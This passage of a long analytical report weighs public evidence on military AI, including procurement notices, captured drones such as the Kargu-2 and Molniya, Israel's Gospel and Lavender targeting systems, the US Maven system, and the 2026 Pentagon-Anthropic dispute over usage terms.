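Officers and bidders both gain from using the label "AI", which inflates counts of contracts as it does counts of budget entries. The CSET definition inflates contract counts further because it includes hardware that only "may" contain or support AI. Bidders can also submit false information. Cheung and Lau identified Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, as the winner of one of the largest DeepSeek-related contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents, though the falsehoods may not have concerned AI.

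Losing access to records distorts measured trends. McFaul and colleagues lacked a set of notices from January to April 2023, so they compared only the later months of 2023 and 2024, because comparing full years would have exaggerated the growth in 2024. If China closes more of its databases, analysts might mistake missing records for a fall in purchases.

Closed databases also make it harder to check earlier work. The requests behind *China's Military AI Wish List* are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite them individually, partly because they considered the material sensitive. Readers largely have to trust the report's selection and translations. By contrast, CSET published the raw contract data from its 2021 study, so other researchers can recode it.

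These errors can make estimates too low or too high. An estimate of total spending based on public notices is probably too low, because the most expensive programmes are secret. An estimate of how many AI systems Chinese troops use could easily be too high, because many of the published projects are trials.

### American and European records

American contract records are much easier to follow. Federal websites list most requests for bids above a low threshold, along with awards, later changes and payments. The military's award data appear after a 90-day delay, but the Pentagon also announces its larger contracts each day. A researcher can therefore often trace one contract for years, which is rarely possible with Chinese notices.

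The Pentagon buys a good deal of AI through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress exempted from most procurement rules to attract companies that do not usually work for the government. The Pentagon often discloses less about these agreements than about ordinary contracts. In June 2025 it announced one with OpenAI for up to $200 million, of which it committed about $2 million at the start. It described the work as prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", which is broad enough to include both targeting and payroll.

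When an agreement runs through an industry consortium, the public record may name the organisation that manages the consortium but not the company doing the work. The same problem arises when the military buys software through a reseller. In these cases, a search by company name will produce too low a total.

The European Union publishes tenders in one database, Tenders Electronic Daily. Its defence procurement rules generally apply to supply and service contracts worth more than about €400,000. They do not cover purchases from another government, and states may withhold information to protect their essential security interests. As in China, the public notices therefore cover ordinary equipment more than the most sensitive weapons. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research, discloses more about participants. It publishes the members of each project and the EU's contribution,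 so readers can see which companies are developing a drone together before any army buys it.

### Company filings, advertisements, patents and papers

Companies listed on a stock exchange have to report their finances and significant contracts, and can face penalties for misleading investors, so their filings are more credible than their brochures. The filings can still omit the most interesting facts. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms manufacturer listed in New York, often announces the value of a contract without naming the customer, and Chinese rules let listed companies withhold state secrets. Business registration records show when a company started and who officially owns it. McFaul and colleagues used these records, together with company websites, to establish that two-thirds of the private suppliers in their study were founded after 2010.

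Advertisements tend to exaggerate what a product can do and who uses it. A Chinese contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model. On that basis, Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek models for intelligence work. The claim may well be true, but the contractor had a commercial reason to make it. It is safer to combine an advertisement with a contract award. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the PLA had ordered underwater vehicles from Tianhe Defense, which advertised one that could dive below 200 metres by itself. The award is evidence that the PLA placed an order, but the depth is only the company's claim.

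Patents and research papers contain more technical detail. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). A procurement notice would be unlikely to mention this. But patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing and keep sensitive military inventions secret, so a count of patents can miss an army's most important work. It can also overstate what the army uses, because many patented methods never become products.

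Papers from military universities sometimes discuss weaknesses that an army would not mention in a policy statement. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology who praised DeepSeek's efficiency, and others who found that a DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. This finding is similar to what a useful test report would contain, but it comes from a small experiment and may not apply to any system that troops use.

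An author's employer can also be a poor guide to whether the work is military. A study hosted by ISDP (2026), a Swedish policy institute, used papers from January 2019 to July 2025 to trace American links with Chinese defence laboratories. The study includes the caveat that calling a laboratory a "defence" laboratory can be a matter of semantics, because many others do secret or military work. A narrow list of laboratories will therefore miss military papers, but broadening it will bring in civilian research. Foreign researchers have also had less to read since April 2023, when CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended overseas access to dissertations and conference papers, among other material.

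### What buyers could require

A military has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recommends using that influence to put general promises about responsible AI into practice. Buyers should first ask whether they need the system, then write requirements they can test. The contract should settle what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable if the system fails. Buyers also need enough expertise of their own to test the supplier's claims.

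For the loitering munition in the earlier examples, the army could require the supplier to report how often the software mistakes a lorry for an air-defence vehicle in different terrain and weather. The contract could also require a record of every software version and a log of each target the operator confirmed or rejected, and give the army the right to repeat the supplier's tests.

The supplier would give this information to the army, which would improve internal transparency but might not inform the public. Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect from all suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test procedures. Publishing these expectations would be more useful to outsiders. If a government published a rule that every targeting system must log the operator's decision, auditors and legislators would know which records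 to ask for, and a rival would learn little about how to defeat any particular weapon.

Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge obstacles including commercial secrecy, a shortage of technical expertise among buyers, and AI models whose workings are hard to explain. Many militaries are also in a hurry. A buyer that wants a prototype in three months may accept the supplier's own test results. If the contract does not give the buyer the underlying data, it may have no right to obtain them after an accident.

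## Captured weapons, images and expert investigations

When a drone crashes behind enemy lines without exploding, investigators can identify its parts and sometimes copy its software, even if the army that used it refuses to publish contracts or test reports. This gives them good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence of who or what chose the target in a particular attack.

### From wreckage to a judgement about autonomy

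Investigators usually start with the processor. Markings on the board give the model and sometimes the date of manufacture, and the maker can confirm the part from photographs. Several recent Russian weapons contain an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computing module that costs a few hundred dollars and can analyse camera images in flight. A drone without a processor of this kind probably could not recognise targets by itself. A drone that has one could use it for at least three jobs:

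- navigation, by comparing the ground below with stored photographs of the terrain;
- tracking, which keeps the drone pointed at a target that an operator has already chosen;
- target selection, in which the software searches the scene and picks what to hit.

Armies have good reason to buy navigation or tracking alone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, largely because the drone no longer needs constant manual control or a stable link. The Jetson is also a common part. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions that the Western drone companies Helsing and Skydio use Jetson boards.

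The camera is weak evidence, because all three jobs require one and so does a human pilot. The radio link is better evidence. If a drone has no antenna or receiver, nobody could have approved its target by radio in the last seconds. But investigators still have to rule out two other explanations before concluding that software chose the target. The pilot may have sent commands through a fibre-optic cable trailing behind the drone, a method both armies in Ukraine use, so a careful examiner looks for a cable spool. The drone may also have been flying to fixed coordinates, like a cruise missile, in which case a person chose the target before launch. Even if the drone has an antenna, software may have made the final decision, either because jamming cut the link or because the operator left the decision to the software.

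If the drone's memory is intact and unencrypted, investigators can also examine its data and software. Stored terrain images are evidence that the drone uses them to navigate. A list of object types suggests that the software can recognise objects, but some types may be left over from the free image-recognition models that programmers often start from, which come with dozens of everyday categories. The most persuasive evidence would be code that passes a recognised object to the steering system without waiting for an operator. With a full copy of the software, investigators could run it on an identical module, feed it pictures and record which objects it selected.

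Investigators can then compare these findings with footage of attacks. Either a pilot or software could have made a drone turn sharply towards a vehicle in the last seconds. Footage is also a biased sample. Film from a drone's own camera usually survives only because the drone transmitted it, over a link that may have let a person control it. A drone without a link transmits no film, so published strike videos probably under-represent autonomous attacks.

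These findings differ greatly in weight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 percent chance that a new drone selects its own targets, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90 percent of self-targeting drones and 60 percent of other drones in the same war contain a Jetson-class module, finding one multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to only 27 percent. If code linking recognition to steering appears in 80 percent of self-targeting drones and 4 percent of the others, finding that as well then multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the chance to 88 percent.

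Even the code shows only what the drone could do. If the software has a setting that makes the drone wait for an operator, as in the earlier example of two identical drones, investigators also need to know whether the crew had turned the setting on that day.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from a United Nations (2021) report that is mainly about breaches of an arms embargo. In the report, released in March 2021, a panel of experts described how Libya's Tripoli government, with Turkish help, drove back General Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. According to the panel, drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It attributed these attacks to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous system.

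The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In its next sentence, the panel stated that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The press noticed the passage about two months later. Axios published *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), but acknowledged in the text that it was unclear whether anyone had died. The Independent published *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, adding in the headline that the drones might have done so "without being instructed to". The passage is only a few lines in a 548-page document, and the United Nations declined to comment on it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

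The panel's wording supports a much weaker claim than the headlines made. Because of the "or", the remotely piloted aircraft could have carried out every attack on the retreating troops. The panel did not give a date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. It cited an annex for the drone itself but gave no source for its statement about how the drone had been programmed. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

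The panel's phrase "suffered significant casualties" added to the confusion. In a commentary that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its legal casebook, the technology site The Verge took the phrase to refer to Haftar's forces. It almost certainly refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel's previous sentence ends with them, and the rest of the sentence containing the phrase describes how their crews tried to avoid jamming.

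STM has made conflicting statements about the Kargu's autonomy. According to The Independent, the company said the drone used machine learning to classify objects so that it could select and engage targets. After the story broke, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports. Its chief executive said at the time that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. A manufacturer has commercial reasons to exaggerate autonomy in a brochure and to play it down during a scandal, so neither statement is strong evidence without access to the software.

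The panel's task of checking who had sent weapons to Libya also affected what it looked for. It listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's breaches of the embargo and gave 27 May 2020 as the date the drone was identified. To prove that breach, the panel had to show that the drone was in Libya and had come from Turkey. It did not need to establish whether a person had triggered an attack. KPBS (2021) reports that the Kargu-2 can work both manually and autonomously, so even a perfectly preserved wreck might not have settled that question without a flight log. The panel's report is good evidence that Turkey supplied the drone, but the claim that the drone attacked people autonomously remains unproven.

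### The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian investigators had much better physical evidence in 2026. On 6 July a Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer reported in The New York Times in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

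Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, lists the investigators' reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Some drones from the attack failed to explode, and investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside them. The data on the module were unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation. Ukrainian experts also said the code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

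The timing gives the claim some support, because *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described AI-enabled Molniyas over the city three days before the deaths. Ukraine therefore did not invent them afterwards to explain the strike.

It is less clear what the software was supposed to decide. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out a propane tank. But BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* (2026) reports that the module could also recognise petrol stations. Under the US definitions, the drone would arguably be semi-autonomous if an operator had studied a photograph of one station and chosen its tanks, because the operator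 would have selected a specific target group. It would be autonomous if it attacked whichever petrol station it recognised. Investigators would need the instructions for that flight, as well as the code, to determine which was the case.

Reporters saw two wrecked drones and photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, even though the finding embarrassed the company, which says it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track resales. The public has only the word of Ukrainian officials and experts for the radio silence and the meaning of the code. Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

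Ukraine is not a neutral examiner, because it is at war with Russia and wants other governments to stop Western electronics from reaching Russian factories. Evidence of Russian "killer robots" helps its case, and Ukraine is itself testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. But its forces also need accurate findings, because jamming the control link does not work against a drone that doesn't have one. An independent laboratory could settle much of the remaining doubt if Ukraine gave it a copy of the module's memory. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that sends its own staff to document captured weapons, has examined many Russian drones in Ukraine, although it needs Ukrainian permission to see them and depends on European governments for much of its funding.

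The Zaporizhzhia case is still the strongest public evidence of a fatal attack by a drone that chose its final target. The missing antennas and radio silence make a human pilot unlikely, though the published summaries do not mention a check for a fibre-optic spool. The code is the main evidence that the drone did not simply fly to fixed coordinates, but nobody outside Ukraine is reported to have examined it.

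### Weaker claims from the same chip

Ukraine's military intelligence agency was more cautious about a cruise missile it examined that summer. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says the module "may indicate" that the missile uses AI, and ends by calling for stronger sanctions. Twelve days later, BlackSeaNews wrote that such a missile could circle an area and use AI to recognise and choose its own targets. Finding the chip does not show that the missile can do this, though it may well be able to.

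Examiners can disagree about a radio link, as they did with the V2U, an earlier Russian drone. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quoted Ukrainian intelligence as saying that the V2U's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The drone had a Jetson Orin in a Chinese minicomputer and only one satellite-navigation module, which the agency took as a sign that Russia expected jamming.

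CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that the V2U was probably fully autonomous, partly because Ukrainian analysts found none of the communication parts an operator would need. But Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem-router that worked with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Wherever the drone had phone coverage, such a modem could in principle have sent video to an operator and received commands. Russia may have built several versions of the drone, or used the modem only to receive reports from it. CSIS also based its judgement on how the drones behaved in battle, including groups that seemed to coordinate using visual markings. That behaviour is better evidence of autonomy than the drone's parts, but it does not rule out an operator who could step in.

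### Parades, arms fairs, videos and satellites

Images are easier to obtain than wreckage, but the state or company that owns the weapon usually decides what they show. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed aircraft and very large uncrewed submarines. Analysts could estimate the vehicles' dimensions from photographs and infer that China wanted rivals to know about them, but they could not tell whether each was a working weapon or a mock-up, how many more there were, or what the software did.

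Visitors to arms fairs can photograph antennas and sensors up close, collect brochures and ask sales staff which features an export customer can buy. But the exhibits can mislead. At a fair near Moscow in 2022, a Russian company exhibited a four-legged robot carrying an anti-tank launcher. Observers soon recognised it as a commercial robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, covered in black cloth. Sales language is also hard to interpret. Around 2019, the Chinese company Ziyan advertised a small armed helicopter drone as able to carry out strike missions autonomously. This might have meant that the drone found its own targets, or only that it flew itself to a place the customer had chosen.

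Official videos of a moving weapon show that it is not an empty shell, but they can be edited to leave out the operator. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. A soldier said that it could identify the enemy and strike. The robot might have done this by itself, or a soldier off camera might have aimed and fired the rifle remotely. Footage from a drone's camera sometimes shows a box closing around a vehicle before impact. This is good evidence that the drone can track a target, but an operator may have placed the box there. An uncut recording of the operator's screen and hands would be much more useful, but armies rarely publish one.

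Satellite images let outsiders see weapons without relying on pictures the owner chooses to release. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres across. A Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone, with a 12-metre wingspan, would span about 40 pixels, but a Kargu-2 drone, roughly 60 centimetres across, would span only two, too few to identify it.

In its work on Libya, the UN panel used satellite images to follow the build-up of cargo at Misrata airport from April to June 2020 and to count 336 vehicles at an Egyptian airbase on 7 June. But the panel noted that satellite images could identify a type of aircraft, not who was operating it. Smugglers at Libyan ports also worked at night or stopped unloading during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites passed over in daylight. Satellites would miss a software update because it doesn't require unloading any cargo.

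### Catalogues of autonomous weapons

Researchers have tried to combine such evidence into lists, and the totals depend heavily on what they include. The best-known early list is a dataset of 381 systems that Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen built for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2017. It included unarmed robots, weapons still in development, and systems that used autonomy only for tasks such as navigation or monitoring their own condition. Only about 50 were weapons already in service that could detect and attack targets without a person's involvement, but many readers took the full total as a count of autonomous weapons. The dataset is older than nearly all the drones in this section, so it is now mostly of historical value.

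Later researchers often chose narrower subjects. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems in 2021 and 24 loitering munitions in 2023, with more detail on how people control each one. Their totals are smaller because of this narrower scope. A 2024 list by Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz cite, covers autonomous command systems as well as weapons in the air, on land and at sea. It could therefore include software that arms inspectors might not recognise as a weapon.

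Applying three possible rules to four weapons from the wars in Libya and Ukraine shows how quickly a count can change.

| Weapon | Does it have any autonomous function? | Has its maker or an examiner said it can select and attack targets by itself? | Is there public evidence that it did so in an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar TB2 | Yes, such as automatic landing | No | No |
| Kargu-2 | Yes | Yes, though its maker later denied it | No |
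| V2U | Yes | Yes, Ukrainian intelligence | Some, from battlefield behaviour |
| Molniya with a Jetson module | Yes | Yes, Ukrainian experts | Yes, but mostly from one side |

The first rule gives four autonomous weapons, the second three, and the third one or two. Also requiring independent examination of the software would reduce the total to zero. Under the second rule, a weapon can be left off the list simply because its manufacturer doesn't boast about it.

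Another problem with incident catalogues is that they often depend on news reports. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, calls the Zaporizhzhia strike one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind and states that the drone independently selected and struck a petrol station. The Insider, however, reports that operators chose the station and the drone failed to reach its target. In the same monitor, OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) relies on Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia was using the drone and does not identify a particular attack. A count of such entries would combine reports of very different quality.

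Ukraine's own public catalogues list weapon parts. Its military intelligence agency (DIU) added 35 electronic components to its catalogue in one update in August 2026, and *DIU has revealed specifications of Russian "Lancet" and "Scalpel" drones* describes interactive 3D models of two loitering munitions on the same site. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP) has a similar database, and *Almost 40 parts of the leading Russian UAV Supercam S350* says the database is meant to help partners investigate supply chains. These records are very useful for tracing a chip to a dealer but a poor basis for counting autonomous weapons, because a navigation computer and a targeting computer can have the same part number.

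In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue that it makes little sense to consider or regulate autonomous weapons as a class, since engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. They want international discussions to focus on particular capabilities, such as path planning or facial recognition, and propose a public database of them. Each entry would describe a capability's likely uses, programming techniques and known risks. For the Molniya, terrain matching and target recognition would be separate entries, so nobody would have to decide whether the whole drone was autonomous.

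The developer of each weapon would keep a longer record, covering areas such as the weapon's components, tests, operator training and use in the field. Conn and colleagues expect most of these records to stay confidential. The public database would therefore help an investigator understand what recovered software was for, but would not list which armies had it.

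## Leaks, suppliers and the use of AI in targeting

Software that recommends targets runs on servers at a headquarters, so investigators cannot recover it from a battlefield. The damage from a strike does not show whether an analyst spent a week on the target or accepted a computer's suggestion in seconds. Most public knowledge of these decision-support systems therefore comes from people who used them, journalists who interviewed them, and the companies that sell the software. Israel, the United States and Ukraine have all used such systems in war. In each case, it helps to separate official statements, witness accounts and the inferences of others.

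### The Gospel and Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew news site Local Call, described software called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb in Gaza. The reporting drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that in 2021 the army's AI had produced 100 new targets in a day, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year.

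In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a second system, which rates people. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Some of the article's claims rest on more witnesses than others, as the copy in the AI Incident Database shows (*‘Lavender’*, 2024).

| Claim | Who made it | The army's position |
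|---|---|---|
| Lavender estimates how likely a person is to be a militant | Several of the officers | It is a database that cross-references intelligence |
| At its peak it marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | It is not a list of people confirmed for attack |
| For junior suspects, officers only had to check that the target was a man | Several of the officers | An analyst must examine every target independently |
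| One check took about 20 seconds | One officer, "B." | No figure given |
| Officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior suspect | Two officers | Commanders assess each strike individually |

Later writers have often broadened the 20-second claim. B. was describing his own work at one stage of the war, and a separate look at the expected civilian harm followed the check. By June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in general.

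The officers also said that Lavender was 90 percent accurate. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war, and the army then approved wide use of the system. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the figure is statistically reasonable for the list they tested. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700. But B. said that officers lowered the score needed for an attack on days when they ran short of targets, which would probably have raised the error rate. The test measured links to Hamas, and another source said the training data included civil defence workers, so some of the people counted as correct may have been civilians.

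### What the army confirms and denies

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database". It also said it did not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". These statements are hard to reconcile with a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the IDF had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The IDF may be reading "predict" narrowly, or the tool may have been a different one, but the IDF has not explained the discrepancy.

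Other denials address a claim that the reporters did not make. In an account published that June and updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the two tools "autonomously select strike targets". In both investigations, the reporters said that human approval had become a formality, not that software launched attacks without it.

The same account addresses this criticism by stating that a suggestion from either tool cannot be the only basis for identifying a target. After the analyst's check, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The account describes the rules, while the witnesses described what people did under pressure in the first weeks of the war, so both could be accurate. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, likewise found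 the two accounts at least partly compatible.

Both sides agree that the tools exist, that the army has used them in its targeting work in Gaza, that the Gospel suggests buildings and other objects, that Lavender combines information about people, and that a person formally approves each attack. In November 2023 the army advertised the Gospel as a way to use "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but it now says that the tools cannot "generate targets on their own".

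The main dispute is over how carefully people checked the targets Lavender suggested. Abraham identified his sources by initials at most, so outsiders cannot question them or confirm what jobs they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

### Later evidence from Israel

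Some of the later evidence doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed the population, troop presence and number of attacks for each. The troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023. This supports reports that the army used software to monitor evacuation and estimate civilian harm, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from, or when and where the army had used any of the tools.

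A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It reported that the checks varied, with vetting of a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that the army had at first required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had attacked people without any confirmation. The army replied that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

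The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. By a rough calculation, 37,000 checks at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours in total, or less than an hour per soldier. Three-minute checks would take about six hours per soldier, and five-hour checks more than 600 hours per soldier. The army could therefore have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each check, but a five-hour review of every name would have taken months of ordinary shifts.

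The same week, The New York Times reported, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The figure of 20 civilians is therefore much better supported than it was in April 2024, but the figure of 20 seconds still comes from one officer.

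In 2025, Microsoft, a supplier, reviewed its business records after the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud. Microsoft said the records supported parts of the report, and it cut off some services. This admission is more credible than promotional claims because it embarrassed the company and lost it business. But Microsoft did not examine its customer's files, so it could not say whether analysts had used the calls to choose targets.

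The most recent testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened in Venice in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the Guardian produced it and that 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel took part. A Guardian editorial, translated in Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), says that Israeli leaders called the film an invented story and that the directors risk losing their citizenship. The newspaper was defending its own film, but it also says that some of the witnesses were proud of their work, so they were not all disillusioned critics. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, conclude that the killing of civilians was "calculated and intentional", which is their inference about the army's purpose. A witness's account of seeing an estimate of civilian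 deaths on a screen is evidence for the narrower claim that the army knew of the risk.

Readers can't add together the source counts of seven, six, a dozen and 24, because the same officer may have spoken to several reporters. The witnesses may also be unrepresentative. Even accurate accounts from people who worked in the busiest target rooms in October 2023 could give a poor picture of later months or other units. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, while another said the permissive limits on civilian deaths applied for most of his service.

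The Post notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. This explains the sources' anonymity and probably keeps more cautious officers silent. Israeli outlets must also submit articles on many security subjects to a military censor, so published accounts may lack details that the reporters had.

### Maven in Venezuela and Iran

The main American system, Maven, began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video, which analysts could not watch fast enough. The present Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines information from many sources and helps staff choose and assign targets. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to set a minimum time for human decisions, calls it a non-lethal application with lethal implications, because the software presents targets and people decide what to do about them.

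On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran, and officials were fairly open about using AI in it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a video on 11 March that AI tools helped his forces sort through data faster and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Human Rights Watch cites officials who credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, and Pentagon figures that showed a surge in the use of Maven. These statements establish that Maven played a large part, but not how many targets the software proposed, how many the staff rejected or how long anyone spent on each one.

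The evidence about the role of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, is weaker. Press reports said that the military had connected Claude to Maven and used it to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in Iran. Earlier reports said that American forces had used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "reports indicate" when describing the use in Venezuela, and notes that the Pentagon has not publicly outlined all its uses of such models. The public accounts do not establish whether Claude suggested places to bomb or summarised intelligence reports for a planner who had already chosen them.

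Errors are even harder to trace to software. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for mistaken strikes and civilian deaths in Iran, and a group of senators wrote to Hegseth on 11 March about the bombing of a school. A wrong target could have come from an old map, a hurried analyst, a misleading suggestion from the software or a combination of these. Investigators would need Maven's records to tell these causes apart.

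Some published claims about Maven are also less well supported than they appear. ARI writes that "recent reporting" indicates that AI has sped up target generation, but the footnote cites a 2014 article and a 2016 study. The claim is probably true, since officials have said much the same, but ARI does not count as an additional source for it.

### The quarrel over Anthropic's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's restrictions on military use became public only because of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. According to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict operations. If those accounts are right, Anthropic did not know exactly how the military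 was using Claude and would have had trouble enforcing its terms.

The Pentagon asked AI companies to permit the use of their systems for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" today.

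Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over the military. The Pentagon's argument is a serious one, because elected governments, not software companies, answer for wars, and a commander cannot easily plan around a supplier who may object halfway through. But "all lawful purposes" would also have covered autonomous weapons, which American policy permits after senior review. The Pentagon's assurance that it did not want them therefore described only its present intention, which it had declined to put into a contract.

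On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and allowed up to six months to replace its products. The Iran campaign began the next day, within that period, so the reported use of Claude there is consistent with the order. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a district court issued a preliminary injunction in its favour on 26 March. On 8 April an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service says this denial undid the injunction.

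OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work at the height of the dispute and published part of the wording. The published text allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction may rule out very little, because the Pentagon's directive requires human judgment rather than manual control.

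These disclosures came from parties with something to gain. Anthropic markets itself as a careful developer, and its statement that Claude was "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used advanced model also advertised the product. Its court filings deserve more weight because a company can face penalties for misleading a judge, but they are evidence only of what the two sides argued about. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

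### Why Ukraine advertises

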